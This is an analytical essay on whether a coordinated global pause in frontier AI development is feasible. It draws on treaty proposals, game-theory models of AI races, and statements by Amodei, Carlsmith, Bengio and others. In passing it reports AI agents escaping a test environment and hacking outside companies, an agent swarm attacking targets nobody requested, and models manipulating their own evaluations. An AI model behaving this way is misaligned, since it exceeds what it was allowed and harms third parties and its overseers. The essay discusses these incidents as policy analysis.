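# Is a Global AI Pause Achievable? How Far Beliefs About Feasibility Explain the Split Between Pause Advocates and Frontier AI Builders

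## What a coordinated pause is, and what it means to say that feasibility divides people

An AI pause is a halt to the training or development of artificial intelligence systems above some level of capability or computing power. Most people who call for one fear that companies will soon build AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task and that nobody will be able to control it, with consequences as severe as human extinction. In a coordinated pause, all the leading companies and countries would stop together on agreed terms, but no such agreement exists.

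Fear of catastrophe does not by itself determine whether a person calls for a pause. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a range of 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, quotes both estimates, which are effectively the same given how loosely each man described the event. Bengio joined a public call for companies to stop training their most powerful systems, which Mila, the institute he founded, publicised in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Amodei's company is a frontier developer, one of the handful, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models.

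The feasibility explanation for the split is that the two camps agree about the danger but disagree about what anyone can do about it. On this account, builders would stop if everyone stopped, but they don't believe everyone will, and they think stopping alone would give the lead to China or to a less careful company.

### From the 2023 letter to 2026

Bengio signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the six months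 to write shared safety protocols for independent auditors to enforce. More than 31,000 people have signed. The signatories did not spell out how anyone would check that a lab had stopped. The labs did not stop, and the institute wrote in its *Statement* (2026) that its call was "not heeded".

The usual reply was that someone else would build the systems anyway. Elon Musk, for example, signed the 2023 letter but also owns an AI company, xAI. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. The reply combines two claims, that stopping alone is useless and that stopping together is impossible, and plenty of people accept the first but reject the second. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, mocks people who think they might build a god-machine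 and remake the world as a paradise, yet dismiss coordinating a large number of humans as delusional. It argues that slowing some AI research is probably worth trying, and that people should think for a decent while before dismissing the idea.

The question of a pause returned in June 2026, when Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote in a post that Claude, the company's model, now produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. They warned that the field was heading toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Fortune (2026) described the post as urging an industry-wide pause, but Quartz (2026) quotes a milder statement, that the world would do well to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. Within two months, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had petitioned the US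 government to help build the tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development.

### Pausing and pacing, alone or together

People in this debate use "pause" for several different things. Pacing, or a slowdown, means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for pacing and explicitly excludes a halt to model training. The 2023 letter asked for a true pause above a fixed threshold, though the signatories said other AI development should continue.

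Either measure can be unilateral, with one company or country acting while others continue. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI paused its own model training in July 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on restraining AI development, separates two kinds of unilateral restraint. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead", using its head start for safety work without falling behind. A developer can also drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Burning a lead gives a developer only as much time as it is ahead, and dropping out leaves the remaining developers as dangerous as before. In the June post, Anthropic made the same complaint about a pause by a single lab. Dawn quotes the company's view that such a pause is "achievable immediately"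 but would mainly change who the front-runner is.

The most detailed example of a coordinated pause is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the computing power, or compute, used to train a model. This limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as much compute. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition would also forbid research aimed at more capable general models.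 These restrictions would last until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades.

So a six-month pause with no stated enforcement and a pause of several decades under inspection are both called coordinated pauses. The claim that a global pause is impossible means little unless the person making it specifies which kind.

Who takes part in a pause matters as much as how long it lasts. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* points out that a voluntary pact among companies can bind only those already worried about the risk, while a government can bind everyone under its authority.

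### Three parts of feasibility

The feasibility of a coordinated pause is the chance that the necessary parties agree to one, that they can verify each other's compliance, and that the pause lasts as long as needed. Someone can think any one of these is likely and the others unlikely.

Scher and colleagues write that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign an agreement. They expect political will to appear once leaders understand the danger, but they don't demonstrate that it would. Carlsmith also thinks people judge the prospects too much by the current political climate, which could shift quickly as AI begins to transform ordinary life. He adds that restraint need not be fully voluntary, since a coalition can use sanctions or other pressure on states that hold out. Some kind of international restraint is therefore more likely than a voluntary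 treaty, though coercion risks war.

The MIRI researchers are most confident about verification. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors have something physical to find and watch. The researchers believe their scheme would work technically if governments adopted it today. Research into better algorithms leaves much less to inspect, so for that they rely on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

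Algorithmic progress could also limit how long an agreement lasts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, which would fall below the threshold at which the treaty requires any approval, so they want to restrict research as well as training. Carlsmith doubts that a halt could hold for several decades, given how many actors might build dangerous AI and how easily a change of leadership could take a country out of the coalition. The treaty's drafters concede that keeping it in force for as long as necessary "may not be practical".

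The three parts affect one another. Carlsmith notes that governments are less likely to set up an agreement they can foresee failing, so someone who doubts verification has reason to doubt agreement too. The chances also multiply. Someone who gives even odds to an agreement, to effective verification if there is one, and to its lasting if verification works would put the chance of all three at one in eight. These chances can change over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), by MIRI's governance researchers, examines how events and changes in AI development could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, even if they came to want to.

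"As long as it needs to" also involves an implicit technical judgment about how long the safety work will take. If a year or two of extra work would do most of the good, political support for a pause only has to last that long, but if the work takes decades, the same political conditions look hopeless. Two people with identical views of Beijing and Washington can therefore disagree about feasibility if they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe.

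### The claim and its test

According to the feasibility explanation, people who estimate the risk similarly split between advocating a pause and building frontier AI mainly because they hold different beliefs about agreement, verification and duration. The explanation does not cover people who think the risk is negligible, since they have no reason to want a pause. It also leaves open whose beliefs are correct, and could hold even if builders are wrong about feasibility.

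The condition about similar estimates matters. Nate Soares of MIRI, in remarks that thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see a chance of 90% or more. If someone at 15% and someone at 95% disagree about a pause, their risk estimates are enough to explain it, whatever they believe about feasibility.

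A simple example from Carlsmith shows how beliefs about feasibility alone could divide people. Two countries can each rush to build superintelligence or hold back. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country gets there first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, you should probably rush too, since getting there first means a lower risk of extinction and a better world if humanity survives. If you expect the rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which is hard to justify. Two officials who accept all these numbers could therefore recommend opposite policies only because they disagree about whether the rival will rush.

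A crux separates those two officials. *Crux*, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, defines a crux for a belief as another belief such that changing your mind about it would greatly change your mind about the first. By this test, feasibility divides a builder from pause advocates if the builder would stop under a reliable agreement that included every serious competitor and had working inspections. If the builder would carry on, something else divides them.

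Carlsmith is the clearest case of a builder who wants global restraint but does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he announced in late 2025 that he was leaving a large grant-making foundation to help design Claude's character. He gives a double-digit probability that AI destroys humanity's future. He thinks its medical and economic benefits do not justify that risk at present, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may do so anyway. But he says he is more worried about misaligned AI than he thinks the median Anthropic employee is, so we can't assume his colleagues share his views.

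The test can mislead because, while nobody is offering to stop, a builder gives up nothing by saying they would stop if everyone else did. A builder can also set the standard for "reliable" so high that no real agreement could meet it, so the test should also ask what evidence of compliance would be enough. Advocates should be asked whether they would start building, or at least stop objecting to those who do, if they became certain that no agreement was possible. Someone who thinks it is wrong to risk killing everyone, even if another company will do it otherwise, would answer no. Feasibility might then be the builder's crux but not the advocate's.

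### What else could divide them

The obvious rival explanation is that people disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues think that researchers are nowhere near aligning superintelligence (getting it to pursue the goals people intend). They also doubt that early AI systems could be trusted to do alignment research for us. A builder who expects automated safety research to succeed may see no need for more than a brief delay.

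A related question is how useful the extra time would be. Amodei now says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. That objection would have applied even if China had joined and no one had cheated.

Some people also think delay itself does serious harm. Carlsmith summarises an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that, if only people now alive count, a slowdown of more than a few years is rarely worth it even when the initial risk is very high, because people go on dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might cure. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other sources at roughly 0.1%. He calculates that delay is worthwhile as long as each year of it reduces AI risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size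 is easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. A builder who weighed the benefits as Bostrom does would reject a long pause however well it worked.

Fear of authoritarian control is harder to classify. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered in January, with China as his leading example. This fear is a doubt about feasibility if the worry is that China would cheat on an agreement, but not if the worry is that China would catch up even while everyone kept to it.

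People can also distrust their own side. Carlsmith's biggest reservation about international restraint is that it tends to concentrate power over AI in a few hands. The MIRI researchers admit that governments could abuse chip tracking and research bans, but answer that the current path could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June post came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. Commercial interest also complicates the crux test because it can influence beliefs about feasibility. People whose fortunes depend on building AI have a motive to conclude that a pause is impossible, and they may sincerely believe it. Companies' actions when stopping would cost them money are better evidence here than their executives'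 statements.

Finally, some developers may refuse to pause. Carlsmith mentions actors who say they will keep building whatever anyone else does. Their position doesn't depend on whether a pause is feasible, but their refusal gives everyone else one of the main reasons to doubt that an agreement would hold.

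## What formal models say: when doubt about an agreement should change a decision

In Carlsmith's example of the two countries, each official was sure what the rival would do. Most people arguing about a pause instead give an agreement some chance of holding, and they have to decide whether that chance is high enough to act on.

### The break-even probability

The decision depends on four numbers. R is the risk of catastrophe if building continues as it is. D is the risk if a coordinated pause holds. F is the risk if someone tries for a pause and it fails, and q is the chance that it holds. F will usually be higher than R, because the more cautious developers lose their lead when a pause fails.

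Trying for a pause leads to D with probability q and to F the rest of the time, so the total risk is qD + (1 − q)F. Trying beats building when

qD + (1 − q)F < R.

The left side equals F − q(F − D). Moving the terms around gives q(F − D) > F − R, and so

q > (F − R) / (F − D).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If R is 25%, D is 5% and F is 35%, the break-even is 10/30, or one in three. Someone who puts q at 50% faces a 20% risk by trying and 25% by building, so they try. Someone who puts q at 10% faces a 32% risk by trying, so they build. They agree about how dangerous AI is, how much a pause would help and how much a failed one would hurt, and they choose differently only because they disagree about q.

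So the feasibility explanation is at least coherent. A builder who says "I would stop if I thought everyone else would" may simply have a low q. But the break-even moves a lot when the other numbers change:

| R | D | F | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 35% | 33% |
| 25% | 5% | 27% | 9% |
| 25% | 5% | 25% | any chance above zero |
| 25% | 20% | 35% | 67% |
| 25% | 25% | 35% | no chance is enough |

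If F is 27%, the pessimist with q = 10% should try too, though the margin is small (24.8% for trying against 25% for building). If D is 20%, the optimist with q = 50% should build. D is mostly a judgment about what safety research could achieve in the extra time. F depends largely on how far ahead the pausing side is, so estimates of the US lead matter to this argument.

The people Soares described put the risk at 90% or more. Since F cannot exceed 100%, a failed pause can raise their risk by at most ten points. If they think a successful pause would lower the risk to 30%, their break-even chance of success is at most one in seven. Feasibility therefore hardly matters to them, and a builder who argues with them about China's intentions will do little to change their decision.

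### Pacts that bind only once everyone has joined

"Trying for a pause" can mean stopping now and hoping others follow, or offering to stop on a date when everyone else does. Doubt about feasibility counts against these two very differently.

To see why, we can split q into the chance *a* that all the necessary parties join and the chance *h* that the pact then holds. A pessimist might put *a* at 10% and *h* at 50%, with R, D and F at 25%, 5% and 35% as before. If their company or country stops first, the pause works only 5% of the time, and the risk is 33.5%. If the pact instead binds nobody until all have joined, a failure to get signatures leaves everyone building, and the risk stays at R. If all do join, the risk is 20%. The total risk is therefore 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 20%, or 24.5%, slightly lower than the 25% risk without a pact.

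In general, the risk under such a pact is (1 − a)R + a[hD + (1 − h)F]. This is lower than R whenever h is above the same break-even as before, and the condition does not depend on *a*. A small *a* makes the offer less valuable but not harmful. The belief that China will never sign is therefore a strong reason not to stop alone but a weak reason not to seek an agreement. The doubt that still matters is about *h*, because a country might sign and then cheat.

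The algebra leaves out some drawbacks of pursuing an agreement. Negotiations take effort, an announced start date gives everyone a reason to speed up before it arrives, and a pact that needs every signature gives each holdout a veto. But these drawbacks are much smaller than the harm of losing a lead.

The employees who petitioned Washington in July 2026 seem to reason this way. According to Axios, they say that "intense competitive pressure" stops any lab from slowing down alone. That belief gives a builder no reason to oppose a conditional pact. A builder who opposes one must doubt that it would hold once signed, doubt that a pause would help, or place a high value on getting AI soon.

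In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) proposes a version in which the brakes are also conditional. She used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets rules against money laundering. Under her proposal, Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in AI doing AI research by itself, attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, or unusual jumps in compute. If the signs appeared, both governments would have specified development steps slowed or stopped. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, so she aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the rational choice. But a government that wants to keep going can dispute whether a sign has appeared.

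### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

So far q has been a number that a person brings to the decision. Game theorists have tried to model how a rival's choice to keep to a pause depends on what it would gain by breaking it.

Axios called the slowdown debate a "classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, a US policy research organisation, works out when the race is such a game. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks.

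In their model, two countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one country will develop AGI, and it gets a payoff A while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower one's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for catastrophe.

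As an example with invented numbers, suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 25%, and start with a small catastrophe cost of 1. If only the US accelerates, it has a 75% chance of getting 10 and a 25% chance of getting 4. That is worth 8.5 on average, or 7.5 after the cost. Each cell lists the US payoff first.

| c = 1 | China: baseline | China: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| US: baseline | 7, 7 | 4.5, 7.5 |
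| US: accelerate | 7.5, 4.5 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The US does better by accelerating in both columns, China does better by accelerating in both rows, and they land on 6 each when they could have had 7. Now raise the cost of catastrophe to 3 and change nothing else:

| c = 3 | China: baseline | China: accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| US: baseline | 7, 7 | 2.5, 5.5 |
| US: accelerate | 5.5, 2.5 | 4, 4 |

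The US now prefers to hold back if China does, since 7 is more than 5.5, but it still prefers to accelerate if China accelerates. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating but can each catch a rabbit alone. The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both countries prefer the one in which both hold back, but neither wants to hold back alone.

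Accelerating gains a country 1.5 whatever the other does, before subtracting c, the expected harm from an AI that escapes control and hurts even the winner. Abraham and colleagues write this gain as (0.5 − x)(A − B). If the rival accelerates, a country suffers c regardless, so it does better by accelerating too. If the rival holds back, a country suffers c only if it accelerates, so it will accelerate only if c is below 1.5. The risk of losing control therefore pushes the game toward a stag hunt only if the expected harm is larger than the advantage from racing.

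*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the same condition as a probability. In its model, nobody gains or loses if nobody builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, that side wins with probability 1 − p, and with probability p the AI is misaligned and everyone is doomed. Racing against a rival who has paused is worse than pausing too when p is greater than W/(W + |Doom|), where W is the value of winning and |Doom| is the size of the loss from doom. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size. The post credits Katja Grace of AI Impacts with arguing over several years that the AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma.

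The harm of losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a player whose rival has really paused won't lose. It does affect how sure a player must be that the rival has paused. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times worse than losing, pausing makes sense only when a player's confidence is at least (1 − p)/(9p), which is 44% if p is 20%, 63% if p is 15%, and 100% if p is 10%. An agreement therefore first becomes stable in principle when p is 10%, but nobody should rely on one at that point because it would require complete certainty. The author acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

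One commenter objected that the ratio might be far less lopsided for a leader who hopes, as in Bostrom's argument, that superintelligence will save them from old age. The author replied that government officials don't seem to think this way, but conceded that lab chief executives might. Someone who values winning as much as they fear doom is in a prisoner's dilemma at any risk below 50%, whatever they believe about Beijing.

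### How much trust a pause needs

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also arrive at a stag hunt, but from a different argument. They take the usual case for a US race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would follow if it were true. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack the data centres first. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. And the few people in charge of it could ignore the checks and balances it was supposed to protect. Given these dangers, they argue, each country would rather that neither built it, and would race only if it thought the other was racing.

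In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in nine. This is why they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement. The threshold depends heavily on the payoff when both hold back, though. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be above one in two.

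They also describe a case where a country races even though it largely trusts its rival. Suppose the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds it, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the US considers those outcomes equally bad, it builds because the risk is lower, even though it is 80% confident that China won't. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than subjugation could accept these probabilities and still refuse to build. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view when he said he would rather accept slavery under the Nazis than risk ending mankind with the first atomic test.

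*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic about voluntary pauses. Its model has a "suicide region", in which each country deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more by coming second. The paper concludes that voluntary agreements probably won't work, since they don't change the payoffs. This seems right about promises with nothing to back them. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, and they rely on inspection to reassure each side about what the other is doing. If countries in the suicide region deploy because they fear coming second, reliable inspection would presumably remove much of their motive.

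*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, calculates separate thresholds for pausing together and pausing alone. Two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, but a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, with a lower probability. The main variable, C, is the cost of losing control relative to the value of a safe victory.

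For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these thresholds:

| What the rival does | Pausing is the better choice if C is at least |
|---|---|
| Pauses | 1.6 |
| Races | 8.9 |

Someone who thinks losing control would be four times as bad as a safe victory would be good should therefore join a pause if the rival will keep it, but not pause alone. Many builders say this is their own position, and it is consistent in this model.

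If one state would win a straight race 80% of the time, it would join a mutual pause for almost any value of C, the harm from losing control, but the state that is behind would join only if C were at least about 3.1. So a large US lead would make a pause more attractive to Washington and less attractive to Beijing. In a small part of the model, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races anyway.

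The assumption that a pause removes all the risk is generous. The 15% comes from surveys of researchers, which the authors admit are very uncertain.

### What rivals know about each other

Several of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which focuses more on corner-cutting than on pauses. Each of n teams has some level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also feel some enmity, e, toward each other. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

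If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), where μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. When μ is at least en, the risk is zero. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these risks to zero and 60%. Risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, which fits the case for an agreement among a few players.

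Surprisingly, the risk for the same two teams at full enmity rises from 50% to 67% if they learn each other's skill levels as well as their own. A leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety.

I don't think this is a strong argument against the transparency that a verified pause would need. The teams in this model learn how close their rivals are, not whether a rival is keeping a promise. They also choose their safety level only once, so nobody can punish a cheat.

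In the second model of Abraham and colleagues, countries choose their pace repeatedly, and AGI may arrive in any round. A country can threaten to accelerate forever if the other one does. This threat works best while AGI is probably still many rounds away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, the countries have fewer future benefits to lose, so cooperation becomes harder to sustain. The threat also requires each country to notice when the other has sped up. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, that adding cumulative existential risk to such games could create conditions for cooperation.

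Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a full stop to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

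At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. In between, both are equilibria, and what a firm should do depends on how its rival will respond. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down against a rival who always races earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 for racing immediately. Under the same assumptions, two evenly matched firms that pace together earn 0.4 each. The loss from slowing against a committed racer is therefore much smaller than the gain from slowing with a rival who reciprocates. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader races forever, even under the strategy that would otherwise support pacing.

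Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can hide new models for a while before deploying them. A firm that breaks the pace builds up a lead until its rival notices, so in the middle range pacing survives only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough. With the profit figures from the example above and a constant rate of disaster, raising that rate from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times as long. People who think AI is very dangerous should accept weaker monitoring than people who think it is mildly dangerous, since both sides have more to lose from a race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest independent evaluators inside companies as a way to shorten the delay.

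*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. With imperfect monitoring, this becomes a war of attrition in which each firm holds out, hoping the other will quit first.

### What the models take as given

None of these models establishes the value of q. Roussel and colleagues assume the 15%, Katzke and Futerman assume the 10, and Abraham and colleagues don't assign c a value. The models can show that a position is consistent and which disagreement would be enough to produce it. A builder with q at 10%, R at 25% and D at 5% is right to keep building if F is 35% and wrong if it is 27%, but the algebra can't determine F.

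The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer whatever helps before the next one. A company has investors, and its staff can leave for a competitor.

The harder problem is that q depends on what people say about it. In a stag hunt both outcomes are stable, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. When American executives say that China will never slow down, Chinese officials have a reason to expect that American companies won't either, and so to keep going. If the officials keep going for that reason, the executives' prediction will have come true partly because they made it.

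## What builders and pause advocates give as their reasons

Some executives who predict that their rivals will never slow down have also said what they would do if those rivals did. Some pause advocates have said what they would do if nobody else agreed to a pause. Comparing these statements gives a rough test of whether the two sides disagree mainly because of their beliefs about feasibility.

### People with similar fears

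The test needs people who are about equally afraid of AI, and few people on either side have published a number. These four are close:

| Person | Stated risk | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Runs Anthropic; wants pacing but rejects a pause |
| Joe Carlsmith | Double digits | Works at Anthropic; wants restraint by all countries |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% (in 2023) | Signed the 2023 call for a pause |
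| Scott Alexander | 25% | Wants a global pause; opposes stopping alone |

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave his figure in an exchange reprinted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The four define the bad outcome differently, so small gaps between their numbers mean little. Three of them favour restraint that covers everyone, and the fourth, who runs a company, does not. Four people can't establish much, but different estimates of the risk don't explain why Amodei and Alexander disagree.

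Many of the best-known advocates don't fit in this table. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to thezvi, the most common route to an estimate above 90% is Yudkowsky's argument that alignment means hitting a very precise target on the first try. thezvi also lists other routes, such as labs botching a method that would have worked, or people aligning the AIs and then using them in ways that doom everyone anyway.

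Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the industry of betting with people's lives. Within days Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) concludes that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point. Amodei admitted that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less serious, and that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models. But he disagreed with Coxon about what to do next, and stayed at Anthropic and proposed that the industry slow down together.

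### How Amodei's reasons changed

Amodei says he objected to the pause proposed in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much, a reason unrelated to China. He compares slowing down to study their alignment with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote this in September 2026, so his recollection may not match what he would have said in 2023.

In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warned that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and well, and he called the passage ahead "both turbulent and inevitable". A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post about the essay, was confused by this, expecting either an international treaty or a race to superintelligence. The commenter asked how plausible it was that Amodei had not yet found evidence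 that would make China stop, and how he could find it. It's a good question for a builder, since a company that studies its own models' failures is better placed than most to produce that evidence.

Amodei has also given a domestic reason why a pause is "just not possible." Besides saying that adversaries would keep building, he complained that many trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against him when he proposed even slight restrictions. An agreement with Beijing would not remove the investors' objection.

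In June Amodei published another essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it as a plan for democracies to cooperate with each other and wall themselves off from autocracies through supply chains and export controls. Three months later he called for frontier AI development to slow down. He says he did so because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it increasingly helped to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack in the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

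Amodei moved from dismissing a slowdown to demanding one because he came to think that the danger was closer and that the time would be useful. Neither reason concerns whether an agreement is possible, so his change of position counts against the view that only doubts about feasibility held him back, at least on pacing.

Feasibility shapes the plan Amodei proposed. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic can't take the other two steps alone. Companies in democracies would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, which Infobae reports would require an antitrust exemption from the US government. Democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian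 governments. Amodei suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and considers it right at the edge of what is possible.

Infobae objects that Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let others inspect it, and that it will keep training at its competitors' pace until the industry, Washington and rival governments all act. That is true, but a company that sincerely blamed feasibility for not pausing would do the same, since a pact would need inspection.

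Amodei also argues that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He backs limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's outputs. In a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in developing AI and should not waste their advantage in compute. A mutual pause that froze everyone at their current level would preserve that lead, so these views are compatible with wanting one, but they also give China a reason to refuse.

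### One sentence in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

Only the worry about authoritarian states depends on what other countries do, and it would largely disappear if China also paused and accepted inspections. The other two would be reasons against a long pause even if China agreed to one.

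All three are reasons to think a pause is undesirable, but none explains why it would be infeasible. The claim that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first is an argument against pausing unilaterally, but it gives no evidence about whether those states would agree to pause.

In the same sentence, Amodei adds in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He does not say that rivals would have to stop too. Taken literally, this means that whether he would stop depends on whether AI can be made safe, and the feasibility of a pause matters to him mainly because it limits how much he can slow down in the meantime.

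thezvi reads the China objection as one about pausing American or Anthropic efforts while China carries on, and considers it manageable, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier forward much after catching up. He wants Amodei to answer a request that Alexander had made. If Amodei thinks an indefinite pause would be desirable so long as it included all the relevant parties, he should say so. If he thinks it would be bad even then, which thezvi presumes, he should say that his other reasons are enough on their own. thezvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, or why Anthropic would notice if it couldn't.

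Part of the November essay suggests that Amodei may be more open to a mutual pause than his sentence implies, though he does not say so there. He says that he founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company can pull its competitors toward better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The theory assumes that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI. If all of them stopped, there would be no race to improve, and this argument for building would no longer apply.

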